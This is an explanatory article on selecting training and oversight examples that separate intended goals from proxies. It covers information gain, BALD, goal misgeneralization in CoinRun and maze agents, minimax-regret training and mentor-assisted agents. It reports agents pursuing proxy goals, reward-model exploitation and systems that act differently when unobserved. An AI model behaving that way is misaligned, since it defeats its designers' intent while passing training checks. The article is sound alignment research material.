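# Choosing training and oversight examples that separate intended goals from proxies

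## The problem, and how to measure what an example can reveal

Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from examples, such as labelled photographs, demonstrations of a task, or judgements about which of two answers is better. Usually several rules fit all the training examples but give different answers elsewhere, and the designers intended only one of them. Choosing examples that distinguish between these rules is a problem for AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. It is also an old problem in statistics, because experimenters with two theories and a limited budget must decide which measurement to take next.

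*Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example of the problem, a classifier that has seen only red squares and blue circles. Suppose its designers want it to pick out squares, so every red square is labelled "yes" and every blue circle "no". A classifier that goes by shape gets all of these right, and so does one that goes by colour. More red squares and blue circles would not help distinguish the two rules, because the rules agree on all of them. A single blue square would, because the shape rule gives "yes" and the colour rule gives "no", so either label from a person would count against one of the rules. A red circle would work equally well.

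The intended goal, also called the true goal, true reward or intended objective, is what the designers want the system to pursue, here "say yes to squares". A proxy is a goal or feature that gives the same answers as the intended goal on most training examples but different answers elsewhere, as redness does here. The candidate goals are those consistent with the data seen so far. A distinguishing example, called a disambiguating example in some papers, is an input, environment, comparison or test on which the intended goal and a proxy give different answers. Systems that act can have the same problem as systems that classify. For example, a game-playing agent can remain competent in a new level but head for the wrong object, which is called goal misgeneralization.

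### Weighing the candidate goals

Bayesian updating gives each candidate goal a probability and revises it as labels come in. For each new label, it multiplies each candidate's current probability by how probable that label would be if the candidate were the intended goal, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Candidates that made the label likely gain probability relative to those that made it unlikely.

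Suppose the shape rule and the colour rule are the only candidates, each with a 50% probability, and labellers make mistakes 10% of the time. Someone labels a blue square "yes". That label had a 90% chance under the shape rule but only a 10% chance under the colour rule, where it would have to be a mistake. The odds in favour of the shape rule therefore rise from 1:1 to 9:1, a probability of 90%. A second blue square labelled "yes" multiplies the odds by nine again, to 81:1, or about 99%. If the second label is "no" instead, the two labels cancel out and each rule returns to 50%. A red square labelled "yes" doesn't change the probabilities, because that label had a 90% chance under both rules.

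That settles what to make of a label once it has arrived. Choosing an example beforehand takes a measure of how much uncertainty there is to remove, and the usual one is Shannon's entropy. For candidates with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in bits. Two equally likely candidates have an entropy of 1 bit, a 90/10 split has 0.47 bits, and certainty has none.

In 1956 the statistician Lindley built a measure of an experiment's worth out of this quantity, meant for experiments whose purpose is to learn something and not to reach a decision. As *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration* recounts, the proposal was to score each possible experiment by the information one expects to hold afterwards, averaged over the results it might give, and to run the one with the highest score. Statisticians now call the improvement over the starting point the expected information gain:

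EIG(x) = H(goal) − Σ p(y | x) · H(goal | x, y)

Here x is the example, the sum runs over the labels y it might receive, p(y | x) is the probability of each label given what the learner believes so far, and H(goal | x, y) is the entropy remaining after seeing that label. The expected information gain is the average drop in uncertainty about which candidate goal is right. It equals the mutual information between the goal and the label. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes expected information gain as widely adopted in current work on choosing experiments.

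With the two rules at 50% each, the starting entropy is 1 bit. Whichever label a blue square receives, one rule rises to 90% and the other falls to 10%, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy. The expected gain is therefore 0.53 bits. With perfectly reliable labels it would be 1 bit, so a 10% error rate reduces the gain by nearly half. A red square does not change the probabilities, so its gain is zero.

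If the learner already puts 90% on the colour rule, the proxy, the same blue square provides only 0.21 bits of information on average. With probability 0.82 the label will be "no", which raises the proxy to about 99% and removes 0.37 bits of uncertainty. With probability 0.18 the label will be "yes", which makes the two rules equally likely and adds 0.53 bits of uncertainty. The survey *Optimal experimental design* (2024) states that the average gain is never negative, and is zero only when the result and the unknown quantity are statistically independent, although a particular result can leave the experimenter less sure than before.

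Expected information gain depends on the learner's current probabilities, so a learner that has mistakenly settled on the proxy gives a low score to the example that would correct it. At 99% belief in the colour rule, the blue square scores 0.02 bits, and if labels cost money, the learner may never request one for it. Yet each "yes" would still multiply the odds of the shape rule by nine, and three in a row would raise its probability from 10% to about 99%. Expected information gain is therefore only as good a guide as the probabilities used to calculate it, and starting probabilities that strongly favour one candidate are a poor choice.

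### Older designs for telling rival models apart

Chemists and statisticians were choosing experiments to separate rival theories long before anyone chose examples to separate goals. *Discrimination among Mechanistic Models* (Box and Hill, 1967) describes a procedure for a researcher who has several possible mechanisms for a process, each with its own mathematical model. After every experiment, the researcher calculates which conditions would best separate the models in the next one. The calculation uses an upper bound on the expected fall in entropy over the list of models, because the expected fall itself involved a difficult integral.

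Cochran (1972), in *Experiments for Non-Linear Functions*, reports one of their simulated examples. The candidates to explain the data were four curves, for chemical reactions of first to fourth order. After four starting runs on a fixed grid, the third-order curve had a probability of 50% and the second-order curve, the true one, had 43%. The procedure then chose the conditions for four more runs, one at a time, and the probability of the second-order curve rose to 56%, 86%, 97% and finally 100% to two decimal places.

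*A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria* (Meeter, Pirie and Blot, 1968) used coins to test whether choosing experiments beats picking them at random. One coin in a set lands heads 45% of the time and the others 50%. The experimenter tosses coins until one hypothesis about which coin is odd is 99 times as likely, given the tosses, as its nearest competitor. In this problem, Box and Hill's rule amounts to tossing whichever coin currently looks most likely to be the odd one. With three coins, the rule took 1,518 tosses on average, against 2,695 when the experimenter picked coins at random. With six coins it took 2,713 against 8,896, and with twelve, 6,060 against 24,206. None of the 300 runs ended on the wrong coin. The saving grew from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 4 as the number of coins increased, as one would hope, since random picking spends a growing share of tosses on coins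 that are already unlikely to be the odd one.

The coin case is easy because the experimenter knows both probabilities exactly, has a complete list of hypotheses, and can toss any of the coins. Most of the difficulty in applying the idea to AI systems comes from one or more of these conditions not holding.

### Uncertainty is not disagreement

Uncertainty sampling takes less work than any of this. It requests labels where the current model's predictions are least certain, and it is among the most common methods in active learning, the branch of machine learning in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people label. It often works, but a prediction can be uncertain for two different reasons, and only one of them concerns which goal is right.

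A purple shape halfway between a square and a circle is ambiguous under both the shape rule and the colour rule, so each rule gives "yes" a 50% chance. The label is as unpredictable as possible, but learning it would not make either rule more or less likely.

| Object | Probability of the shape rule | Entropy of the label | Average entropy of the label once the goal is known | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
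| Red square | any | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Blue square | 50% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Blue square | 10% | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Purple in-between shape | any | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

When the learner considers the intended goal and the proxy equally likely, uncertainty sampling ranks the blue square and the purple shape equally, because both have a label entropy of 1 bit. Once the learner assigns 90% probability to the proxy, uncertainty sampling ranks the purple shape higher, even though its label cannot help distinguish the intended goal from the proxy.

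The last three columns of the table are a second way to compute the expected information gain. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, made this version the standard one:

EIG(x) = H(label | x) − average over candidates of H(label | x, candidate)

The two formulas are equal, but the second is easier to compute. The first requires updating the candidates' probabilities for every example under consideration and every label it might get, then measuring the entropy of each updated set. When the candidates are all the possible settings of a flexible model, that entropy is hard to compute and may not even be well defined. The second uses only the entropies of labels, which take one line of arithmetic for a yes/no label. The score is high when the candidates' combined prediction is uncertain but each candidate is confident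 in its own. Houlsby and colleagues interpreted this as looking for the input on which the candidates disagree most, and named the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD). *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which used BALD to decide which galaxy images to send to volunteers for classification, describes the same idea as "confident disagreement".

Box and Hill had reached the same point by a different route. They pointed out that it is not enough to experiment where two models' predictions lie furthest apart, which according to Cochran is the tempting choice, because the precision of those predictions also matters. If both predictions are imprecise, even a wide gap between them does little to show which model is right.

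Houlsby and colleagues also explain why pure entropy sampling goes wrong in classification. The method came from regression problems where the measurement noise is the same everywhere, so the second term of the formula is constant and can be dropped without harm. In classification the noise varies from input to input, and earlier toy demonstrations had shown such methods repeatedly querying the same noisy region or points near the decision boundary. In alignment work, the noisy regions are likely to be the questions on which the instructions are vague or reasonable people differ, and querying them gives no information about the proxy.

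Both BALD and Box and Hill's procedure choose examples one step at a time. They pick the best next example, get its label, update, and repeat. Finding the best whole set in advance is computationally intractable in general, and Houlsby and colleagues cite results showing that the one-step rule can come close to it. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), however, regard the one-step rule as generally suboptimal. Their *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* reviews newer methods that train a policy to plan a whole sequence of experiments. The one-step rule remains the common choice, and BALD itself is still in use. *BALD-SAM* (2026), for instance, applies it to choosing where a person should click when outlining an object in an image. In a deep neural network, averaging over all the settings consistent with the data is impossible in practice. Practitioners instead measure disagreement within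 a sample of networks, which will not reveal a proxy that every network in the sample shares.

### Information that matters for nothing

BALD rewards any reduction in uncertainty about the model, even one that won't affect any prediction we need. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) gives an extreme case. Suppose we want to predict an unknown smooth curve between 0 and 1, but measure it only at widely spaced points well outside that interval. As the number of points and the spacing between them grow, the information gained about the whole curve goes to infinity, while the information gained about the curve between 0 and 1 goes to zero.

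In practice, this problem appears when there is a lot of unlabelled data. In one experiment, BALD chose from pools of between 100 and 100,000 inputs. Test accuracy fell as the pool grew, because a larger pool contains more unusual inputs and BALD tends to select them. BALD can do worse than choosing inputs to label at random.

Their correction is the expected predictive information gain (EPIG). The designer specifies a distribution of target inputs, the ones on which predictions will matter, and EPIG scores an example by how much its label is expected to reduce uncertainty about the label of a randomly drawn target. In the toy case, BALD gives the blue square 0.53 bits no matter how rare such objects are in use. EPIG gives it 0.32 bits if all later objects are blue squares or red circles, assuming that their labels contain slips at the same 10% rate. The score falls to 0.03 bits if one later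 object in ten is of either kind, and to zero if all of them are red squares or blue circles.

That last zero is reasonable if the forecast about future objects is right, but relying on such a forecast is risky when the aim is to rule out proxies. A proxy causes harm in situations that training did not contain, and Bickford Smith and colleagues allow the designer to draw target inputs from the unlabelled pool when nothing better is available. If that pool resembles the training data, the method will give low scores to the examples that separate the intended goal from the proxy. The correction helps only when the target distribution includes the situations in which pursuing the wrong goal would do harm, weighted by something other than their past frequency. The formula does not determine that distribution, so the designer must choose it by judging what deployment will involve.

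### Learning what people want, and getting a network to want it

The discussion so far assumes a learner that keeps a list of candidates and weighs them. This fairly describes the task of finding out what people want. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe collecting human judgements for language models as a problem of deciding which comparisons to put to which annotators to learn the most about what people prefer. Expected information gain is one score currently used to make that choice. Another is D-optimal design, a classical criterion that picks the set of examples that most reduces the uncertainty in a model's parameters.

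Getting a neural network to adopt the goal is a different task, and the literature often conflates the two. Ordinary training gradually adjusts a network's weights until its outputs fit the labels. It doesn't keep a list of possible goals or assign probabilities to them. Many settings of the weights fit the same labels, and which one training reaches depends on the algorithm, the architecture and what the network learned before. Training generally tends towards features that are simple and easy to learn. If colour is easier to learn than shape, a network trained on red squares and blue circles will probably use colour, even if a Bayesian observer of the same data would give colour and shape even odds.

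The gap remains after the distinguishing examples are added. Two labelled blue squares took the Bayesian learner to 99%. If the same two are added to a training set of 1,000 red squares and blue circles, a network that goes purely by colour still gets 99.8% of the examples right. The network can remove the remaining error by switching to shape, or by keeping colour and memorising the two exceptions. The Bayesian learner didn't have the second option, because "colour, except for these two" was not on its list of hypotheses. So enough examples to *identify* the intended goal may be far too few to *instil* it. How many copies or variations the network needs depends on training, and can't be calculated from information gain.

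Tamkin and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that the network's own features matter. They let image classifiers request labels by uncertainty sampling. Networks pretrained on a large, general image collection benefited, and selected examples in which the intended and misleading features conflicted. Networks of the same kind that started from random weights gained nothing from choosing examples and sometimes did worse. The relevant attributes were also much easier to separate with a simple linear rule in the pretrained networks. The experiment did not test or isolate a preference for simple features, but it does show that the same selection rule can succeed or fail depending on the network's prior training.

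People often apply methods from the first task to the second. Bickford Smith and colleagues mention that BALD is often used with models whose updates are not Bayesian. Rainforth and colleagues list this as an open problem, because the effects of training one kind of learner on data chosen to inform another are poorly understood. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of fitting language models to human preferences, contains both tasks in sequence. Developers first fit a reward model, which scores outputs, to people's comparisons, and then train the language model to score well. Liu and colleagues warn that the second stage may exploit errors in the reward model. Because the reward model is itself a neural network, it can still score by a proxy even when well-chosen comparisons identify what people want.

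### What any method needs

Under any scoring rule, choosing examples can work only if the intended goal is among the candidates, someone can obtain an example that distinguishes it from the proxies, and that example's label is correct.

If a candidate goal starts with zero probability, Bayesian updating cannot raise it. Suppose that the designers want "anything red or square", but the learner knows only the shape rule and the colour rule. Blue squares labelled "yes" favour shape, and red circles labelled "yes" favour colour. The learner attributes the conflict to careless labelling and hovers around 50%. If it sees only blue squares, it does worse, becoming almost certain of the shape rule, which is not the intended goal. *Optimal experimental design* states that the standard method for telling models apart assumes the true model is in the set. Rainforth and colleagues describe what can happen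 when it is not. Because the model is used to choose the data as well as to fit them, the method may keep selecting near-identical measurements and never select one that would show the model is wrong. In their example, the model is a straight line. The measurements it predicts will be most informative are always at the two ends of the range, and these will never reveal that the true relationship bends in the middle.

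A distinguishing example may also be unavailable. When the pool contains only red squares and blue circles, every item has an expected gain of zero, so ranking them doesn't help. Sometimes a designer can easily make the missing example, for instance by painting a square blue. Building a convincing example is much harder when the intended goal and the proxy would lead an AI system to behave differently only after it had gained real power, or only when it was certain that nobody was watching.

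Random labelling errors reduce the information each example provides (0.53 bits at an error rate of 10%, 0.28 at 20%, 0.12 at 30%, and none at 50%), but more labels can compensate at any rate below 50%. Liu and colleagues describe preference models that include a reliability parameter for each annotator, so that a system can give more weight to a careful person's answers or send that person the harder questions. Systematic errors are far more dangerous. If the labellers judge by colour, or if ambiguous instructions lead them to, they will label every blue square "no". Two such labels bring the learner to 99% confidence in the proxy, and a third raises the odds to 729:1. This calculation treats the labels as independent evidence, but all three repeat the same mistake. Distinguishing examples are especially prone to this problem because labellers' habits come from ordinary cases, and these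 examples are unusual by design.

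## Game agents that learned where the coin was

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and tries to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates the levels, so memorising a few of them doesn't help. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used the game in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* for the first experimental demonstration of goal misgeneralization. They trained a neural network by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to reward. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

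The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. During training, getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward, and the agent had learned to go right.

Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from failures of capability, such as an agent falling into the first pit of an unfamiliar level. Capability failures pose no risk beyond accidents, but an agent that keeps its skills and pursues the wrong goal can use those skills to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. Their formal definition compares two explanations of an agent's path, that it came from maximising some reward or from a fixed rule for turning observations into moves. If the agent scores badly but the reward explanation fits its path better, it has misgeneralized its goal. In a small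 grid world, this calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a mostly random path. The calculation is intractable in larger environments, so researchers have to judge from behaviour there.

But the same behaviour can fit more than one proxy. The CoinRun agent might have learned "go to the wall" rather than "go right", so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. The network also had a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the training of the part that chooses moves. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no significant difference. One training run had therefore taught the two parts of the network different proxies for reaching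 the coin.

### How much variety it took

One remedy is to train on some levels where the coin is elsewhere. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of training levels, the agent went for it far more often in tests. Randomizing the coin's position in more levels helped further.

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. They found that scattering coins over only the last fifth of each training level was enough for the agent to learn to collect coins anywhere in a level.

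Separating the goal from its proxy was harder in mazes. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and when they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. They then trained with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16. Performance on fully random mazes improved as the region grew, but the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that a mouse heading for the corner ends up close to any cheese within a few squares of it. Mazes like these do distinguish the two goals, but the mouse loses little by heading for the corner instead of the cheese.

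The reward was correct in all these experiments, since in every level the agent received it only for getting the coin or the cheese. Shah and colleagues' main point is that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct, because training only tests its behaviour in the situations it meets there. They distinguish this from specification gaming, in which the designers reward the wrong thing and the system exploits the mistake.

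One of the researchers' own examples shows that even informative feedback may not be enough. In a grid world, an agent earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which destroyed monsters but earned nothing. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields was nearly always sensible. When the researchers let the agent run for 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and so collected fewer apples. The agent had received points for apples and never for shields, so an observer with the full record could have worked out what the points were for. But training did little to make the network use that information, because collecting too many shields barely lowered its score in the first 25 steps. Agents trained on 100-step episodes experienced periods without monsters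 and learned the intended behaviour.

The same thing can happen without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples, each evaluating an expression with two unknowns by asking the user for their values. When asked for 6 + 2, the model asked what 6 was. The ten examples fitted both "ask something, then answer" and "ask for what you need, then answer". An example with no unknowns would have distinguished the two rules.

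### Colour, shape and accidents of training

If designers could predict which proxy a network will prefer, they would know which distinguishing examples to build. Langosco and colleagues looked for such preferences with another maze. In training, the agent earned its reward by reaching a yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between matching the colour and matching the shape. It chose the yellow gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem). Whether that was a mistake depends on what the designers intended, since nothing in training favoured lines over yellow things.

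*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reproduced the preference for colour, but found that changing only the random seed used in training could switch an agent's preference to shape. It traced the behaviour to which of the image's red, green and blue channels the network had arbitrarily come to use for detecting the goal.

Brown and Young (2026) found the opposite tendency in a much larger study, *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to pursue objects with particular colours and shapes, such as a red cross, then gave each agent 276 different pairs of objects to choose between. Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did. Each agent's choices were also fairly consistent, since a single score for each object, fitted to some of those choices, correctly predicted which object the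 agent would favour in about 90% of the pairs left out. So the agents had something like stable preferences between objects they had never had to choose between in training, but those preferences depended on details of the set-up.

Brown and Young also trained most of their agents in two stages, with a different goal in each. Preferences from the first stage survived the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it, and the agent developed a much weaker preference for the new feature than it otherwise would have. This is a reason to include examples that distinguish the intended goal from its proxies early in training. By the time designers discover a proxy and add examples against it, the network may already rely on the proxy too heavily to learn much about anything else. Brown and Young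 did not directly test whether adding such examples early prevents this.

### Why rare distinguishing levels do not count for much

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) examined shares of distinguishing levels below the 2% that the CoinRun result might suggest is safe. It also examined whether a different training objective could work with these smaller shares.

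They first classify levels. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and V(π; θ) is its expected return in level θ under the intended goal, which is the average total reward it collects, with later rewards counting slightly less. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. If the proxy is "go to the corner", a maze with cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest path to the corner also leads to the cheese. A level is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return under the intended goal. The definition requires only one such policy because others may do well by luck. For instance, when walls cut off the corner, no policy can reach it, so every policy is optimal for the proxy, including one that goes straight to the cheese.

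Now suppose that a share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing, that a larger share β of the levels in deployment is, and that the rest are non-distinguishing. Ordinary training tries to maximise the average return over the training levels. In practice it stops at something near the maximum, say within ε of it. The first theorem states that if returns lie between 0 and 1 and α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that pursues the proxy optimally in deployment and satisfies both

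V(π; training) ≥ max V(training) − ε

V(π; deployment) < max V(deployment) − βC

where V(π; training) and V(π; deployment) are averages over the two sets of levels, and "max" is the best average any policy could achieve. The policy passes as near-optimal in training and then loses more than βC in use.

The proof uses a policy that follows the proxy in every level. This policy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level. Distinguishing levels make up a share α of the total, so its average loss is at most α. If 1% of levels are distinguishing, the average loss is at most 0.01, and a training process that can stop at any policy within 0.01 of the best average can stop at this one. If every level in deployment is distinguishing and C = 0.8, the same policy would lose more than 0.8.

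The theorem proves only that such a policy exists. One of the experiments confirmed that whether training finds it depends on what the network learns easily. In a maze with cheese and a dish, the researchers varied how many layers of the agent's input showed the dish's position, while always using one layer for the cheese. When each had one layer, even ordinary training worked fairly well with only a small share of levels that distinguished the two goals. Adding layers for the dish made ordinary training much more likely to produce an agent that went for the dish.

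### Training against the worst case

Averaging is what makes the rare levels unimportant, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues replace the average with a worst case. They use regret, the gap between the return a policy gets in a level and the best return available there:

G(π; θ) = max V(θ) − V(π; θ)

The minimax regret objective is to find the policy with the smallest regret when an adversary chooses levels to maximize that regret. Suppose a mouse runs to the corner and never collects cheese that was 20 steps away. At the discount rate in these experiments, collecting the cheese would have earned a return of about 0.98, so the mouse's regret in that maze is about 0.98, whether such mazes make up one in 10 training levels or one in 100,000.

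The second theorem states that if π comes within ε of the smallest achievable worst-case regret, then for any mixture of levels in deployment

V(π; deployment) ≥ max V(deployment) − ε

If a policy can see which level it is in, it can in principle act optimally in every level, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε under any mixture of levels, including the one in deployment, and this bound does not depend on the share α.

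The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary could have chosen. It also assumes that the adversary always finds the worst levels, and it weakens in proportion to how far a real adversary falls short. If the agent cannot see everything about its level, zero regret may be impossible and the bound gains another term. When levels that separate the proxy from the intended goal are rare, a proxy-follower can easily get within 0.01 of the best average, but training an agent to within 0.01 of the best worst case requires an adversary that can find those levels.

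It is important that the adversary selects levels by regret and not simply by low score. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried an adversary that picked the levels where the agent's return was lowest. In the corner maze, for most of the training distributions they tried, around 80% of the levels it collected were mazes where walls blocked every route to the cheese. Agents can't learn anything from such mazes, and agents trained this way did badly even in ordinary ones. An unsolvable maze has zero regret because the best possible return is also zero.

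### How an adversary finds the levels

The simplest adversary in the experiments uses a method called prioritized level replay (PLR). It keeps a collection of levels, 4,096 in these experiments, and alternates between two activities:

1. It draws new levels from the training distribution, runs the current agent in them without training it, and estimates the agent's regret in each. The levels with the highest regret go into the collection and push out those with the lowest.
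2. It picks levels from the collection, favouring those with high regret, trains the agent on them, and updates the regret estimates.

At first the mouse does badly in every maze, so most solvable mazes have high regret. As it learns to reach the corner, regret falls in the mazes with cheese there, and those mazes drop out of the collection. The few mazes with cheese elsewhere remain and make up a growing share of training. Their regret falls too once the mouse learns to go to the cheese in them.

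PLR can replay a rare level many times, but only after the training distribution supplies one. A method called ACCEL also edits levels. After training on levels from the collection, it makes a dozen small random changes to each, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting position, and estimates the agent's regret in the altered versions. This can turn a single maze with cheese in an unusual place into many similar ones. In the main experiments, the edits could not move the cheese, so ACCEL could produce new distinguishing levels only from ones the training distribution had already supplied.

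Both methods need to know the best return available in a level, which is usually unknown. The practical estimate is the highest return the agent has achieved in that level minus the agent's current average return. For comparison, the researchers also computed the exact maximum with a program that solved each level.

### What the experiments found

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three maze environments, each on a 13-by-13 grid. In Cheese in the Corner, the proxy is to go to the top left corner. In Cheese on a Dish, it is to go to the dish on which the cheese usually sits. In Keys and Chests, the mouse needs keys to open chests and earns reward only for chests. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. The distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse that collects every key wastes time. Distinguishing levels made up between 0.001%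 and 10% of the training levels, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and all the tests used distinguishing levels.

| Environment | Ordinary training on random levels | Regret-based training |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Failed until about 10% of levels were distinguishing | Every method succeeded at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a Dish | Succeeded from about 1% | Succeeded at some shares where ordinary training failed |
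| Keys and Chests | Failed until about 10% | ACCEL with exact regret succeeded at every positive share; with estimated regret it did worse than ordinary training |

ACCEL with exact regret also succeeded in the other two environments at every positive share of distinguishing levels, down to one in 100,000. If ACCEL drew one new level for each of its 256 parallel games in every round, it would have drawn only about 16 distinguishing levels at that share over a full training run in one of the cheese environments. Editing those levels produced enough training material to change what the agent pursued.

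The agents failed mostly because they pursued the wrong goal, not because they lacked skill. Those that did badly in levels that separated the intended goal from the proxy still did well in ordinary levels, and they scored highly on measures of pursuing the proxy. Some successful agents still had blind spots. When the researchers tried the cheese in 122 different positions in one maze, these agents failed to collect it in some of them.

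Ordinary training needed 10% here, while 2% was enough in CoinRun, which suggests that no single percentage is safe. The games, networks and training settings all differ. Longer training can lower the requirement a little, as expected if it brings the agent closer to the best average. In Cheese on a Dish, when 0.1% of levels distinguished the intended goal from the proxy, the agent gradually stopped misgeneralizing as the researchers extended ordinary training beyond 200 million steps. At lower percentages, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret methods achieved in 200 million.

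Keys and Chests shows what can go wrong when regret is only estimated. The practical estimate depends on the agent having done well in a level at least once. In a maze with 10 keys and only 3 chests, an agent that keeps collecting keys seldom opens the chests quickly by chance. Its highest recorded return is therefore too low, and so is the estimated regret, so the adversary fails to select the levels where the agent falls furthest short of what is possible. Editing seems to have made this worse by giving the adversary more freedom to follow misleading estimates. The researchers solved the problem by calculating regret exactly, but their program compared 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests for each level and required complete knowledge of the game's rules. Nobody has a comparable program for most real tasks.

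When no training levels were distinguishing, neither PLR nor the main form of ACCEL had any to find. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then let ACCEL make edits that could move the cheese anywhere in the maze or swap the numbers of keys and chests. With those edits, ACCEL filled its collection with distinguishing levels regardless of the training distribution, and it could prevent misgeneralization even when that distribution contained none. The designers still had to include the cheese's position among the things that might vary, although they did not need to know that the mouse was heading for the corner.

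### Two conditions that games satisfy easily

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that agents can be trained in distinguishing levels once those levels have been identified, and that the reward in them is reliable.

The first is plausible for many physical tasks. Engineers already train robots in simulators, and learned models of environments can generate a wide range of situations. But simulator designers will leave out variations that never occur to them. Shah and colleagues point out that training always holds many features fixed without anyone intending it. In their example, an assistant arranges someone's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. It learns to book restaurants, when it should have learned to book whatever that person preferred. A designer in 2018 would have had to think of a pandemic to build an example that separated these two goals.

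One experiment suggests that an adversary can get some use out of examples that only partly resemble the situation of concern. The training mazes that distinguished the goal from the proxy had cheese only within a limited region around the corner, while the test mazes had it anywhere. Ordinary training did badly whatever the size of the region. The regret methods increased the share of the distinguishing mazes, and in some cases that was enough for the mouse to find cheese across the whole maze.

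The assumption about reward is more troublesome. In the cheese mazes, the program has the cheese's location and rewards the agent for reaching it, so the reward is as reliable in a strange maze as in an ordinary one. Designers of real systems usually check their reward functions on ordinary cases, but distinguishing levels are unusual. Suppose a reward function has a bug that rewards standing in the corner whenever the cheese is in the middle of the maze. An agent that correctly goes to the cheese would then have high regret under that function, so the adversary would select those mazes and train the agent to go to the corner.

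An adversary can magnify such errors. An agent that ignores a bug affecting one level in 1,000 loses at most 0.001 reward on average, so ordinary training can miss the bug for the same reason it misses rare distinguishing levels. But a regret-seeking adversary selects levels where the agent earns much less than the maximum, so it will keep presenting levels with the bug until the agent exploits it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in such cases and suggest that future methods treat the intended goal as uncertain there, but none of their experiments involved a faulty reward.

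### Asking an expert instead

If nobody can build levels that distinguish the goal from its proxy beforehand, the agent will first encounter one in deployment. Shah and colleagues suggest preparing for this by keeping several models that all fit the training data and deferring to a person whenever they disagree. They note that requiring unanimous agreement can make the system too cautious. The method also works only if the models have learned different goals. Models trained from different random seeds would probably have disagreed about whether to pursue the yellow gem or the red line, since changing the seed was enough to change some agents' preference. In CoinRun they might not have disagreed at all, because Langosco and colleagues found that agents from different seeds consistently ran to the right.

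Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested a less demanding version with a single CoinRun agent. They trained it with the coin always at the right-hand end, then studied when it should ask for help in levels where the coin was randomly placed. Whenever it asked, an expert agent that had trained on randomly placed coins supplied a move.

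They first had the agent ask for help whenever it was unsure of its next move, using five different measures of uncertainty. All five did better than no help, and about equally well. But the agent asked mostly when it had reached the far right wall and found no coin there, and rarely when it came to the coin in the middle of the level. This is the weakness of uncertainty sampling again, because an agent that has firmly learned to go right is not uncertain when it passes a coin.

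The researchers then tried an anomaly detector, which flagged observations unlike those from training. It did better, particularly when it used the agent's internal representation of the scene rather than the raw image. But asking for help at random moments worked significantly better than asking based on uncertainty about moves, and about as well as asking based on anomalies. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests have an advantage because they bring in the expert early, before the agent has run past the coin.

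To find out whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two more systems to decide when to ask for help, this time with access to the test levels. Such access is unrealistic in practice, but it shows how much room there was for improvement. Both systems did far better than any earlier method. The one that received the raw image asked for help 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that received only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time with a coin present and 13.4% without one. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state probably did not represent the coin at all. This fits the earlier finding that a visible coin made no significant difference to the critic in Langosco and colleagues' agent.

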